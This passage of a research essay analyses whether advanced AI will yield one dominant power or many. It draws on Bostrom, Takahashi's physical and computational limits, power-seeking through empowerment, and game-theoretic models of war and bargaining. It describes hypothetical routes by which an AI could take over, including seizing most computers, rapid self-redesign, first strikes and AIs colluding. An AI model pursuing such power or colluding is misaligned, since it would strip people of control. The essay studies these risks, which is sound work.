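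*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) gives three further reasons to expect many powers: extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and the gaps between competitors are narrow. Takahashi's arguments about the limits of computation support the same conclusion. Even some who expect a decisive lead have become less sure of the reasons. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that a key argument in his earlier case that one project could win even if AI progressed fairly gradually was "importantly flawed".

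Finally, the others could act together. In the worked example, they remain the larger side for about seven months. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* (2026) judges that a coalition against Anthropic would still be stronger than the company, but perhaps not for as long as it would take to form. Acting early is also dangerous. The Foresight Institute warns that anyone who expects a rival to take over the world soon has a reason to attack first, even if the takeover is impossible. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* describes the same temptation for states, which might decide that crippling a rival's AI projects is their safest option. A coalition against the leader may therefore prevent a singleton by starting the kind of war that the peacekeeping conditions are meant to avoid.

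### How close the leading developers are

In late 2026 the leading developers are close in capability, judging by their released models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the top of public rankings, and the lead has changed repeatedly.

This is evidence that ideas still spread quickly and that no developer has kept a large public lead, but it does not show that the gap will stay small. The rankings also leave out companies' unreleased models. In Bostrom's example, the two projects are only six months apart and stay fairly close until the leader reaches the crossover. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading AI developers believed machines were beginning to accelerate their own development. If they are right, the importance of a lead depends on how long the acceleration takes. A one-month lead would matter little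 if the acceleration took ten years, but might be decisive if it took two weeks.

We also can't infer how many independent powers there will be from the number of developers. Grace points out that copies of one AI could do most of the world's work without that AI controlling anything, because the copies would serve customers with different aims. Conversely, AIs from three companies could act as one power if they colluded.

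### Can a society of many agents be a singleton?

A singleton in Bostrom's sense can contain any number of agents with different goals, so control by "one agent" is compatible with a society of many agents. A democratic world republic would qualify. So would a population that had come to share the same basic values, or one whose members all followed a moral code that rewarded those who followed it and was strict enough to coordinate them. *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a 1998 mailing-list message apparently by Bostrom, had already stated that the idea "does not imply a unity of mind".

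Yamakawa's society comes close to meeting this definition. Its agents share a goal and must obey an arbiter's rulings, so the system controls how they use resources. It can also deal with threats to its authority by suspending agents. If all this worked reliably across the whole world, the society would be a singleton, even without a central controller. If a storm split the society and each half obeyed a different arbiter, it would stop being a singleton until the halves were reunited. On the distant planet it might never be one, because Bostrom says that even a world government doesn't count if independent powers elsewhere are within reach, and people on Earth might be such a power.

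Yamakawa's system resembles Torres's friendly supersingleton, a world order run by a friendly superintelligence. Torres shared Yamakawa's worry about individuals armed with dangerous technology, and thought states would be unable to control them. Yamakawa called Torres's proposal consistent with his own assumption that an AI system arbitrating human conflicts on the basis of a common value would reduce the risk of human extinction. He considered his own system different because it was distributed and already feasible.

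The difference is more in how the AI is built than in how much authority it has, since both would have AI rule on human conflicts. One advantage of a distributed system is that it can survive the loss of some of its agents. But all of Yamakawa's agents serve the same goal, so a mistake in that goal would affect all of them, just as a mistake in its goal would affect Torres's superintelligence.

Other writers use "singleton" more narrowly. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, applies the term only if humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), defines a singleton as an AI that has gained overwhelming intelligence through self-improvement, or the organisation controlling that AI. Inoue contrasts this with a multipolar world of competing powers and with an "ecosystem", a Japanese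 idea in which AIs, people and companies depend on one another. Under Inoue's definition, Yamakawa's society is clearly not a singleton.

Whether to call his society a singleton is therefore a question of definition, and so is much of the apparent conflict between Bostrom's prediction and the Japanese hope that many agents will live together. Both could turn out to be right if the agents set up a binding system to settle their disputes.

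Inoue and Bostrom also disagree on an empirical question, whether powerful AIs will continue to need one another. Inoue argues that they would protect the ecosystem because its collapse would threaten their own goals. An agent far enough ahead of the others would no longer have that reason. How fast a leader can improve, how fast others can copy it, and whether those others would act together in time are also empirical questions.

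Bostrom pointed out that when one state among many is badly governed, its people can leave, other states can overtake it, and their success can inspire reform. In a bad singleton, these protections disappear. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the related concern that a company that built the first AGI might become a world government, even though nobody had designed or tested its rules for holding political power. If Yamakawa's common system went wrong, the practical test would be whether agents or people who thought the common goal was mistaken could get it changed, and whether they would still control enough hardware to refuse to follow it if they couldn't.

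## Physical and computational limits on domination by one agent

An agent that wanted to control all the others might be physically unable to do so. Takahashi explored this possibility in the 2018 paper (English version 2023) that is the source of the third peacekeeping condition. He assumed that somebody will eventually build any technology that is physically possible and economically beneficial. He also assumed that inventions spread to everyone after a certain time and that temporary imbalances of power even out. The last two assumptions already favour coexistence.

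### Four futures and six constraints

Takahashi described four long-term outcomes. In the upper-bound scenario, machines stay below the human level and never learn to act without instructions. In the ecosystem scenario, machines act for themselves, but their performance levels off before any of them can gain a decisive strategic advantage. They depend on one another, and nobody can shut them down, for the same reason nobody can shut down the internet. In the multipolar scenario, an agent could gain such an advantage, but treaties, politics or the agents' dealings with one another prevent it. In the singleton scenario, one agent keeps improving itself until it gains that advantage.

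A multipolar world and an ecosystem can look identical, with many powerful agents and none in charge, so the agents couldn't easily tell which one they lived in. The difference is whether any one agent could take over. In the abstract of his original conference paper, Takahashi wrote that a singleton is "technically denied" in the ecosystem but not in the multipolar world. Monitoring and treaties in a multipolar world therefore have to work every year, because a single failure could produce a permanent ruler. In an ecosystem, a failure might cause a war, but the survivors could try again.

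Six constraints decide which scenario comes about.

| Constraint | What it limits | What follows while it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human instructions | The upper-bound scenario |
| Self-improvement | Finding a better design for the same computing power | Agents get no further than human designers can take them |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | Computation per unit of energy | Performance far above the human level takes a lot of energy |
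| Physical infrastructure | The speed of developing new hardware | An agent can't quickly rebuild itself into something far stronger |
| Relative advantage | Turning better predictions into dominance | A modest lead is not enough |
| Locality | Acting quickly over long distances | Spreading out brings only a limited advantage |

If machines become autonomous but the other constraints stop any of them from getting far ahead of the rest, the result is an ecosystem. To become a singleton, an agent has to breach or avoid all six constraints. It could do so by taking over most of the world's computers, which Takahashi called an outward intelligence explosion, or by repeatedly rebuilding its own hardware, which he called an inward one. He thought the outward route was especially difficult because the agent would have to overcome both relative advantage and locality. If agents can breach every constraint,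 keeping the world multipolar may depend on whether designers can limit the agents' tendency to acquire resources.

### Energy and time

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A switch in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, several thousand times as much. Takahashi estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, and that an arithmetic operation requires roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules. On those figures, a machine could match the brain on a hundredth of a watt. He concluded that physics allows machines as capable as people to use little energy, but that far more capable machines would need a lot of it.

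There is plenty of energy, however. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that physical limits would allow 10⁴⁰ operations a year on Earth, enough to simulate 10¹⁷ workers. Using Takahashi's figure for the energy per operation, this many operations would take about twenty times the energy people use now. Takahashi also noted that the Landauer limit doesn't apply to computations that erase nothing, such as some quantum ones.

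The limit also applies to every agent. If all hardware were as efficient as physics allows, no agent could gain an advantage through better chips, but one with 90 per cent of the energy could still do nine times as much computing as all the others combined.

The time it takes to test new hardware ideas limits how quickly an agent can improve its infrastructure. Physical experiments can't run faster than the processes they study. Simulation often doesn't help, because a simulation detailed enough to reveal new physical behaviour generally runs slower than the real process.

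In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proved that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one round of improvement (the "generation time") shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is very unlikely. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but better training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

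A minimum generation time doesn't keep rivals level, though. Ord describes a model from 1985 in which computing speed doubles after two years and each doubling halves the time to the next, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed stays finite, but before the end of the fourth year it is doubling every month. A three-month lead makes the leader about 9 per cent faster at the start, but eight times as fast once speed is doubling monthly. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and so to make a single winner more likely.

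### How much foresight computing power buys

Takahashi argued that when agents have similar physical resources, the one that can best predict what the others will do has the advantage. But the computation required grows quickly as an agent predicts further ahead. If each further step of foresight doubles the work, a thousand times the computing power adds only about ten steps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An agent would therefore need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other to be sure of staying ahead.

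Ten doublings of computing power may still give an agent a large advantage. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. If each doubling added 60 rating points, ten would add 600, and the stronger player would win about 97 per cent of games (ignoring draws). That would be enough for most purposes, but Takahashi's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires an effective answer to every move, and that player would have less than a 5 per cent chance of winning a hundred games in a row.

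The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, rejects the more general argument that hard problems will keep AI weak. As in joint planning, proofs of difficulty matter less when a good answer is enough. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible. The proofs also ignore differences in the speed of each agent's hardware and code, and small advantages can compound. These are good objections to any claim that AI can't greatly surpass people, but they are weaker against Takahashi's claim about rival AIs, because the rivals can all use approximations and fast code.

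A rival with a better algorithm, however, could look twice as far ahead on the same hardware if its method multiplied the work at each step by 1.41 instead of 2. For example, it could look 80 steps ahead instead of 40. The old method would need about a trillion times the computing power to do the same.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a famous conjecture about such costs, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, the time needed grows exponentially with n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

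2^O(n log log n / √log n)

which grows more slowly than an exponential, but only slightly. They propose falling back on an older and weaker conjecture, from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict.

This discovery does not yet help any agent see further ahead. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved one of the algorithms but estimated that, on general problems, it would still beat older methods only above about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. No algorithm in a broad class that includes it could beat them below about 2^6000 variables, and the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result was still theoretical but opened the possibility of much more efficient computing. The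 result also shows that part of the constraint on relative advantage rests on conjectures that a clever agent might overturn, which makes that part much less reliable than the limit set by the speed of light.

### When attack is easier than defence

The difficulty of prediction protects a weak agent only if an attacker has to predict what it will do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours attack, particularly on critical infrastructure, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw while the defender has to fix them all. If a defender has 1,000 weak points and each is 99.9 per cent secure, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37 per cent. The attacker doesn't need to predict which one will fail, because it can try them all.

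AI may also help defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the offence-defence balance as how much each side must invest to win, and AI could reduce that investment for either side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that software for finding security flaws helps both those who patch them and those who exploit them, and that the balance can shift unpredictably.

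When attack is easy, it is harder for any agent to be safe, but also harder for one agent to rule. A dominant agent must be able to counter every move, and even weak agents would have attacks it couldn't stop. During the Cold War, the US invested heavily in a defence against nuclear missiles but never made it impenetrable. To dominate under such conditions, an agent would have to disarm all its rivals at once. Their unpredictability would give them little protection if it could do this. Otherwise, the likely result is a world that satisfies Takahashi's condition, because it has no ruler, but is in constant danger of war.

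### Distance and agreement

Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, the distance along the surface to the opposite side of the Earth. A question and its answer therefore take at least 133 milliseconds. A local agent that reacts in one millisecond could make more than a hundred moves in that time. Takahashi compared this delay to the brain's response time of about 100 milliseconds, which depends on the brain's size and the speed of its nerve signals.

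A large agent could station copies of itself around the world in advance. Takahashi replied that the copies must share information and agree if they are to act as one. The CAP theorem limits how well they can share information. No procedure can guarantee that they agree if even one copy may fail, according to the 1985 proof by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which also makes it hard for Yamakawa's agents to replace an arbiter.

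For example, suppose three copies have to decide whether to seize a power station. One votes yes, another votes no, and the third is silent. If the first two wait, they may wait forever, because the third may have crashed. If they decide without it, it may just have been slow, and it may already have acted on the opposite decision. For any fixed procedure that prevents conflicting decisions, some sequence of delays will keep the copies from ever deciding.

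Takahashi acknowledged that in practice a system can often wait until the fault is repaired. The proof therefore limits how quickly a scattered agent can be sure of responding, but the agent may still respond quickly enough most of the time. Its copies could also follow standing orders without consulting one another. But if they did so for long, they might form different local values, and the would-be ruler would face the problem that Yamakawa's agents had on their planet.

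The agent's opponents would have at least as much trouble coordinating, because a coalition of different agents has more to disagree about than copies of one program and also needs to communicate over long distances. An agent with its main computers in one building would have internal delays of microseconds. It would be slow to act on the other side of the world, but it could plan much faster than a worldwide coalition could agree on a response.

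### A chance lead made permanent

Takahashi allowed one important exception to his argument. An agent might by luck gain an almost decisive advantage in resources and use it to advance further before the others caught up, making its lead permanent. He compared this to a "frozen accident", a term from biology for a chance outcome that can't be reversed because so much has come to depend on it. The genetic code is the usual example.

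Whether an accident gives one agent lasting control depends on how long its rival needs to recover and how long the leader needs to make its advantage permanent. If a flood destroys the rival's chip factories, the rival might need 18 months to rebuild them. A leader that needed a year to secure control would succeed, but one that needed two years would not. If AI halved both times, the outcome would be the same. But AI may speed up research more than construction, which would help the leader in this case. Takahashi's assumption that inventions spread at a constant rate is a weakness here because, as Bostrom noted, copying would have to speed up as much as research to cancel the leader's gain.

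The exception also makes it harder to tell a multipolar world from an ecosystem. If luck could produce a singleton, then domination was always technically possible, and the apparent ecosystem was actually a multipolar world. Agents that wanted to stay independent would be wise to assume that domination is possible. As one precaution, they could help any agent that suffered a disaster rebuild quickly, even a rival.

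### The upper bound in late 2026

The upper-bound scenario looked possible in 2018 but no longer does, because AI now surpasses people in some of the hardest intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

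Autonomy is now a matter of degree. Takahashi's later paper *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* proposes a seven-level scale for scientific AI. Majdoddin's work on 3-SAT would fall somewhere in the middle of any such scale, because Anthropic's Claude models searched the literature, developed the proofs and drafted the paper, while he chose the research questions and decided on every statement. An inward explosion would eventually require AI to run the whole chain from mine to chip factory without people, which no AI does yet.

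The constraint on self-improvement also looks weaker. Takahashi thought it depended on whether a mind consists of modules that designers can improve separately. If a design has ten parts with 100 options each, testing the parts one at a time takes 1,000 trials, but testing every combination takes 10²⁰. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small changes that add up. This suggests that AI systems are modular enough to improve part by part, although people made most of those changes.

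By their estimate, better algorithms, better chips and higher spending together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold advantage, which would give Takahashi's ten extra steps of foresight, equals a three-year lead.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

Limits on domination would matter less if capable agents did not seek power. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an ideally intelligent agent would seek it even if its goals were benign. They start from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weights each by how likely it is given the agent's experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No machine could do all these calculations, so they study Self-AIXI,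 a version that learns by predicting its own actions.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what happens next. An agent facing two doors that lead to different rooms has one bit of empowerment, and one facing eight such doors has three bits. If all eight doors lead to the same room, it has none. Hayashi and Takahashi show that one term in Self-AIXI's objective also appears in an approximate measure of empowerment:

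variational empowerment = empowerment − D

Here D is the difference between the agent's current way of acting and the best possible one, summed over future steps. As the agent learns, D falls to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent will prefer situations that leave it many options, even if these bring no immediate reward. On the usual account of instrumental convergence, agents want power as a means to their goals. Hayashi and Takahashi think curiosity can also lead an agent directly to seek power, so even an AI scientist interested only in the truth might do so.

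The equation alone does not show that the agent looks for situations with many options. When D reaches zero, the approximate measure equals the true one, but the true one could still be small. The paper therefore relies on the further argument that getting high rewards often requires control, which is plausible but close to the usual account. It also assumes unlimited computing power and memory, which Takahashi's constraints rule out, and it reports no experiments.

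If this is even approximately right, giving every agent a good goal will not remove the danger, because more intelligent agents have a stronger desire for more options, whatever their goals. This is why Hayashi argued for an immune system. Yamakawa's assumption of good faith would be least reliable for the most capable agents, and peace would depend more on what those agents were able to do.

However, an agent can seek options without seeking control. If it relied on other agents, as those in Inoue's ecosystem do, destroying those agents would reduce its options.

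## Formal models of balance, bargaining and monitoring

If capable agents tend to seek power whatever their goals, peace among them has to rest on something other than their intentions. Political scientists have studied this problem among states for decades. States can't be sure of one another's intentions, and no authority can police their agreements, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Their models don't assume the good faith that Yamakawa's thought experiment did, so they are a harder test of the three peacekeeping conditions.

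### Why states balance

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a balance of power can form without anyone intending it, as a by-product of states trying to survive, much as a market price is a by-product of people trying to make money. Under anarchy, each state has to look after itself. When another state grows much stronger, it can build up its own forces or find allies. Waltz expected states to join the weaker coalition when they are free to choose, because the stronger one is the greater threat to them. Whether real states behave this way has to be checked against the historical record.

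John Mearsheimer started from similar premises and arrived at offensive realism, the theory on which Yamakawa drew. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, summarises it as a limitless struggle in which states constantly seek more power to make themselves more secure. Waltz's states mostly want to keep what they have, so AI agents like them would help preserve a world without a dominant agent. Agents like Mearsheimer's states would each try to become dominant, and only the resistance of the others would stop them. *Instrumental succession* (2026) expects something closer to Mearsheimer's world, arguing that where companies and countries compete to build powerful systems, each AI and its controllers have strong incentives to keep acquiring resources.

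Waltz and Mearsheimer agreed that two great powers are safer than many, because each has only one serious rival to watch and neither depends on allies that might desert it or draw it into a war. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer had argued the opposite in 1964. They thought that with more powers, each has more partners and more varied interests, and can give less attention to an arms race with any one rival. This dispute matters for the proposal by Doya and colleagues to spread power over many agents, but the number of powers alone may not determine whether they fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that a factor such as multipolarity explains a war between rational states only if it creates a specific obstacle to a settlement that both sides would prefer. The number does matter in one way, because if there are only two agents and one becomes stronger, the other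 has no third agent to ally with.

### A peace treaty for superintelligence

Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applied the theory to AI. Tinnirello thought it very likely that people would use AI for war, although some hope it will help humanity overcome war and injustice. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, cite Tinnirello on states' suspicion of one another's AI development. They also cite Yamakawa's 2019 paper for the point that the lack of global peace makes developing AGI riskier.

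Carayannis and Draper worry that a state might use a superintelligence to fight a war for world domination, or that the superintelligence might fight one on its own behalf. For the second case, they rely on Turchin and Denkenberger's argument that any AI with goals affecting the whole Earth will also acquire the sub-goal of defeating its actual and possible rivals. Even a benevolent superintelligence might acquire this sub-goal, because it would want to reach everybody to protect them, for instance from other superintelligences. This argument is close to offensive realism, with AIs in place of states.

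Carayannis and Draper propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty. It would formalise the peace that already exists between most states, end declarations of war, and seek to end current wars, including civil and cold wars. It would also aim to prevent a pre-emptive attack on a new superintelligence that meant no harm. By signing, a state would reassure others about its intentions and learn something about theirs from how they responded. Carayannis and Draper hope the treaty might also influence a superintelligence, particularly one that valued peace.

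In a longer early version with almost the same title, Draper (2020) wanted to tie the treaty to a breakthrough in fusion energy, which he expected between about 2025 and 2035. His model was the Baruch Plan, which had tried the same with fission. He conceded that the strategy could not cope with non-state actors, which is a large exception because private companies build most of the leading AI systems. The treaty also addresses present intentions better than future ones, since a signatory may be sincere when it signs but find, once it has grown stronger, that the terms no longer suit it.

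### Coalitions and the member nobody needs

Without an enforceable treaty, a weaker agent needs allies. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) model the alliances of leaders who want more resources but restrain that desire to keep their countries in existence. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define two kinds of stability. An international system is stable if no state could lose its sovereignty. Resources are stable if the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies are more vigorous than others.

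The book's *Summary and conclusions* reports support in both theory and evidence for the idea that states pursuing narrow national interests can produce a stability that ensures sovereignty under anarchy. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, state a related result more cautiously. In a version of the model with no outside enforcement of agreements, they conclude that a balance of power ensures sovereignty in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

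A small example shows how such a balance could work. Suppose resources measure fighting strength, everyone knows the shares, and any coalition with more than half of the total can eliminate the rest without losses. With shares of 40, 35 and 25, any two agents can stop the third. The two largest might still be tempted to eliminate the smallest and divide its resources so that each has exactly 50. But the smallest can make the largest a better offer by giving it 10 without a fight, which changes the shares to 50, 35 and 15. The largest then has as much as it would have had after the war, without the risk.

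After that, nobody can profit from an attack. The agent with 50 can't defeat the other two, because together they also have 50. The agent with 35 won't help it eliminate the smallest, because if the agent with 50 gained anything from that war, it would have a majority and would attack its helper next. All three agents keep their independence, but one had to give up resources, so in the terms of Ordeshook and colleagues, the original three-agent system was stable but its resources were not.

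If a fourth agent is added and the shares are 30, 30, 30 and 10, any two of the large agents can stop the third, so none of them can dominate. But no coalition needs the smallest agent, because any winning coalition that includes it would also win without it. Nor can it protect itself by giving its resources to another agent, since they are too few to bring that agent up to half. The other three can eliminate it, take a third of its resources each, and still be in balance. Takahashi's condition allows this because no agent dominates before or after the elimination.

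| Shares | Smallest coalitions with more than half | Position of the smallest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 35 / 25 | Any two agents | Either of the others may need it |
| 30 / 30 / 30 / 10 | Any two of the agents with 30 | Nobody needs it |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 40 and 30; 40 and 20; 30, 20 and 10 | The middle two need it against the largest |

In the last row, the smallest agent's safety depends more on the sizes of the others than on its own size. It again has 10 per cent, but this time the agents with 30 and 20 per cent need it, because without it they have exactly half and can't outvote or outfight the agent with 40.

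Humanity might be the small member of such a society. If it controlled 10 per cent of the resources and three AIs controlled 40, 30 and 20 per cent, the two smaller AIs would have a reason to protect it, because they would need its share to hold more than half. But if all three AIs grew at the same rate while humanity's resources stayed the same, the two smaller AIs would soon hold more than half by themselves and lose that reason, even though no AI had become hostile or dominant. A balance of power can therefore keep a world multipolar without protecting every member, so weak members, including people, also need some other protection.

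The other agents may have reasons to spare a small one. Eliminating it might use up more resources than they would gain, and it might do something they can't do for themselves. The example leaves out war costs, geography, economic growth and preventive war, all of which the 1989 book brings into the theory.

AI agents could also upset the model by merging, which states rarely do. The agent with 35 refuses to help the one with 40 because it wants to go on existing separately. If the two were copies with the same values, neither might care which of them survived, and together they would have 75. Applying "no dominant agent" to AIs therefore requires finding out which agents would be content to merge, as well as measuring each agent's share.

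### Why rational agents would fight

A coalition model shows who would win a fight but not why anyone would start one. Fearon's starting point is that war destroys things, so two rational opponents should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Let the whole value of what they dispute be 1. The stronger side wins all of it with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs of war are *c*₁ and *c*₂. War is then worth *p* − *c*₁ to the stronger side and 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to the weaker. Both prefer a peaceful settlement that gives the stronger side a share between

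*p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂

If two sides dispute a prize worth 1, the stronger has a 0.6 chance of victory, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, then war is worth 0.5 to the stronger side and 0.3 to the weaker. Any split that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. So unequal power alone doesn't cause war, because the terms of peace can reflect the imbalance.

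The range comes entirely from the losses that war would inflict on both sides. If each side's loss were only 0.01, the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61, and a small misjudgement could take the parties outside it. Yamakawa hopes that stored copies would make agents less desperate to survive, but such agents would also lose less by going to war, which would narrow the range.

Sometimes the thing in dispute seems impossible to divide, as when two agents need the same site for incompatible projects. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that war is itself a kind of lottery, and one that harms both sides. The agents could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the harm. In the example, that would be worth 0.6 to the stronger side and 0.4 to the weaker, which is better for both than war. This works only if the loser accepts the result.

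Fearon found two main reasons why rational opponents might still fight. One is that they know things about themselves that they have an incentive to misrepresent, and the other is that they can't commit to keeping an agreement.

Private information can cause a war. Suppose the weaker agent's cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.3, with equal probability, and only that agent knows which. With the lower cost it will fight unless it gets at least 0.35, and with the higher cost it will settle for 0.1. The stronger agent can demand 0.65, which the weaker agent will accept in either case, or 0.9, which it will accept only if its cost is high. Demanding 0.9 gives the stronger agent an even chance of getting 0.9 and an even chance of a war worth 0.5 to it, for an average of 0.7. Since this is more than 0.65, it demands 0.9, and half the time the result is a war that neither side wanted.

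Talking first doesn't help, because the weaker agent would say its costs were low whether or not they were. Fearon proved a more general version of this result. If one side makes a final demand after the other has spoken, and doesn't choose that demand at random, the other side's words affect neither the demand nor the risk of war.

His historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had fully explained how it meant to win, its plan would have been less likely to work.

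AI agents might do better here. Fearon notes that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances. Generals with the same reports may still disagree because war is too complicated for them, and superintelligent agents should make fewer such mistakes. If the stronger agent in the example could also inspect the other's records, it would demand 0.65 or 0.9 depending on what it found, and there would be no war. But the agent making the demand would get all of the benefit, so the other would have little reason to open its records voluntarily.

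Better information doesn't always favour peace either. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more certain that Hitler was an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Mutual monitoring could lead an AI agent to the same conclusion about a neighbour.

### When power is about to shift

The second obstacle, commitment, is more serious for a society of AIs because it can cause a war between agents that understand each other perfectly. Suppose the stronger side's chance of victory is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.9 in the next period and stay there. The disputed resource yields an income of 1 per period, and a war reduces each side's income by 0.1 per period from then on. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value income one period ahead at 90 per cent of income now, so an income of 1 in every period is worth 10 today.

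If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per period, worth 3 in total. If it waits, its chance of victory drops to 0.1 and the cost of war cancels even that, so it would accept nothing rather than fight, and the rising side could take everything. Even if the rising side offers all of the first period's income to keep the peace, that is worth only 1, so the declining side attacks. A lasting division of, say, 0.6 to 0.4 would have been better for both.

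In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. It doesn't have to think its rival unusually greedy, since any agent in the rival's position would have an incentive to demand more. Better communication, Yamakawa's answer to suspicion between groups, would not remove this cause of war.

This version assumes that the rising side will set all the later terms and press its advantage to the limit. Powell more generously asks how much the rising side could credibly promise if it kept only what it could get by fighting. After the shift, fighting would bring it 0.8 per period, leaving 0.2 per period for the declining side. Including the first period's income, the declining side could expect a total of as much as 2.8, which is more than 1 but still less than 3.

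Powell's general condition for war is

δM₁(*t* + 1) − M₁(*t*) > B − [M₁(*t*) + M₂(*t*)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining parties can secure by fighting, B is the total value of the resource, and δ is the discount factor. The left side of the inequality measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side measures what the two parties save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 and the right side is 10 − (5 + 3) = 2, so war breaks out.

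A slower shift would be much safer. If the rising side's chance of victory grew from 0.6 to 0.9 over six periods, by 0.05 at a time, a peaceful settlement would be possible at every step, even if that side drove the hardest bargain it could. It could keep no more than 0.25 of the first period's income, however. The danger therefore depends less on how unequal the agents become than on how quickly power shifts relative to how often they can adjust the terms.

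A smaller shift in power can lead to war when agents are very patient. As the discount factor approaches 1, Powell's condition for this kind of war becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of victory and *d* is the fraction of the total value that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the total value, the increase has to exceed 25 percentage points. If backups and automated rebuilding cut the damage to 2 per cent, an increase of just over 2 points is enough.

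This is the main weakness of distributed power as a condition for peace. Under Doya and colleagues' proposal, power could be divided fairly among several kinds of agents, and war could still break out if one of them were about to receive a major upgrade. The others would have a reason to attack even if everyone agreed that power was balanced today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay posted on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to states and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

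A related danger arises if attacking first improves an agent's chances of winning. Suppose the stronger side wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if its opponent does. It will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65 of the disputed resource. But the weaker side, which would win with probability 0.55 by striking first, won't let the stronger side have more than 0.55. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, but neither can trust the other to respect them.

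Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had often caused a war by itself. European leaders held extreme views about this advantage in July 1914, yet they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thought first-strike advantages did more harm by narrowing the range of workable settlements, which made other problems harder to solve. The problem might be worse for agents that fought with software, since a first strike could disable an opponent before it noticed anything.

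### Whether AI agents could bind themselves

States find it hard to make promises that bind their future governments, but an AI agent could perhaps build a promise into itself and let others read the code. In the example of the power shift, suppose the rising agent contained a rule that it would never take more than 0.65 of the income. The declining agent could then count on 0.35 per period, worth 3.5 in total, and would no longer gain by attacking. The rising agent would also benefit from restricting itself, because it would get 6.5 in total, compared with 5 from a war now.

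*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists difficulties with commitment and trust among seven factors that can make groups of advanced agents dangerous. It names mutual simulation and transparency as a promising direction for research, along with institutions and monitoring that preserves privacy. Mutual simulation and transparency deserve attention because they could remove a cause of war that diplomacy can't remove.

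Being able to read an agent's code does not fully guarantee that it will keep a promise, however. The other agents need to know that the code they read is the code that is running, and that no copy without the promise is running elsewhere. A modern AI model may have no line of code that contains the promise. An agent might also keep its own promise but build a successor that never made one. These gaps matter more the longer an agreement is supposed to last and the faster the agents redesign themselves.

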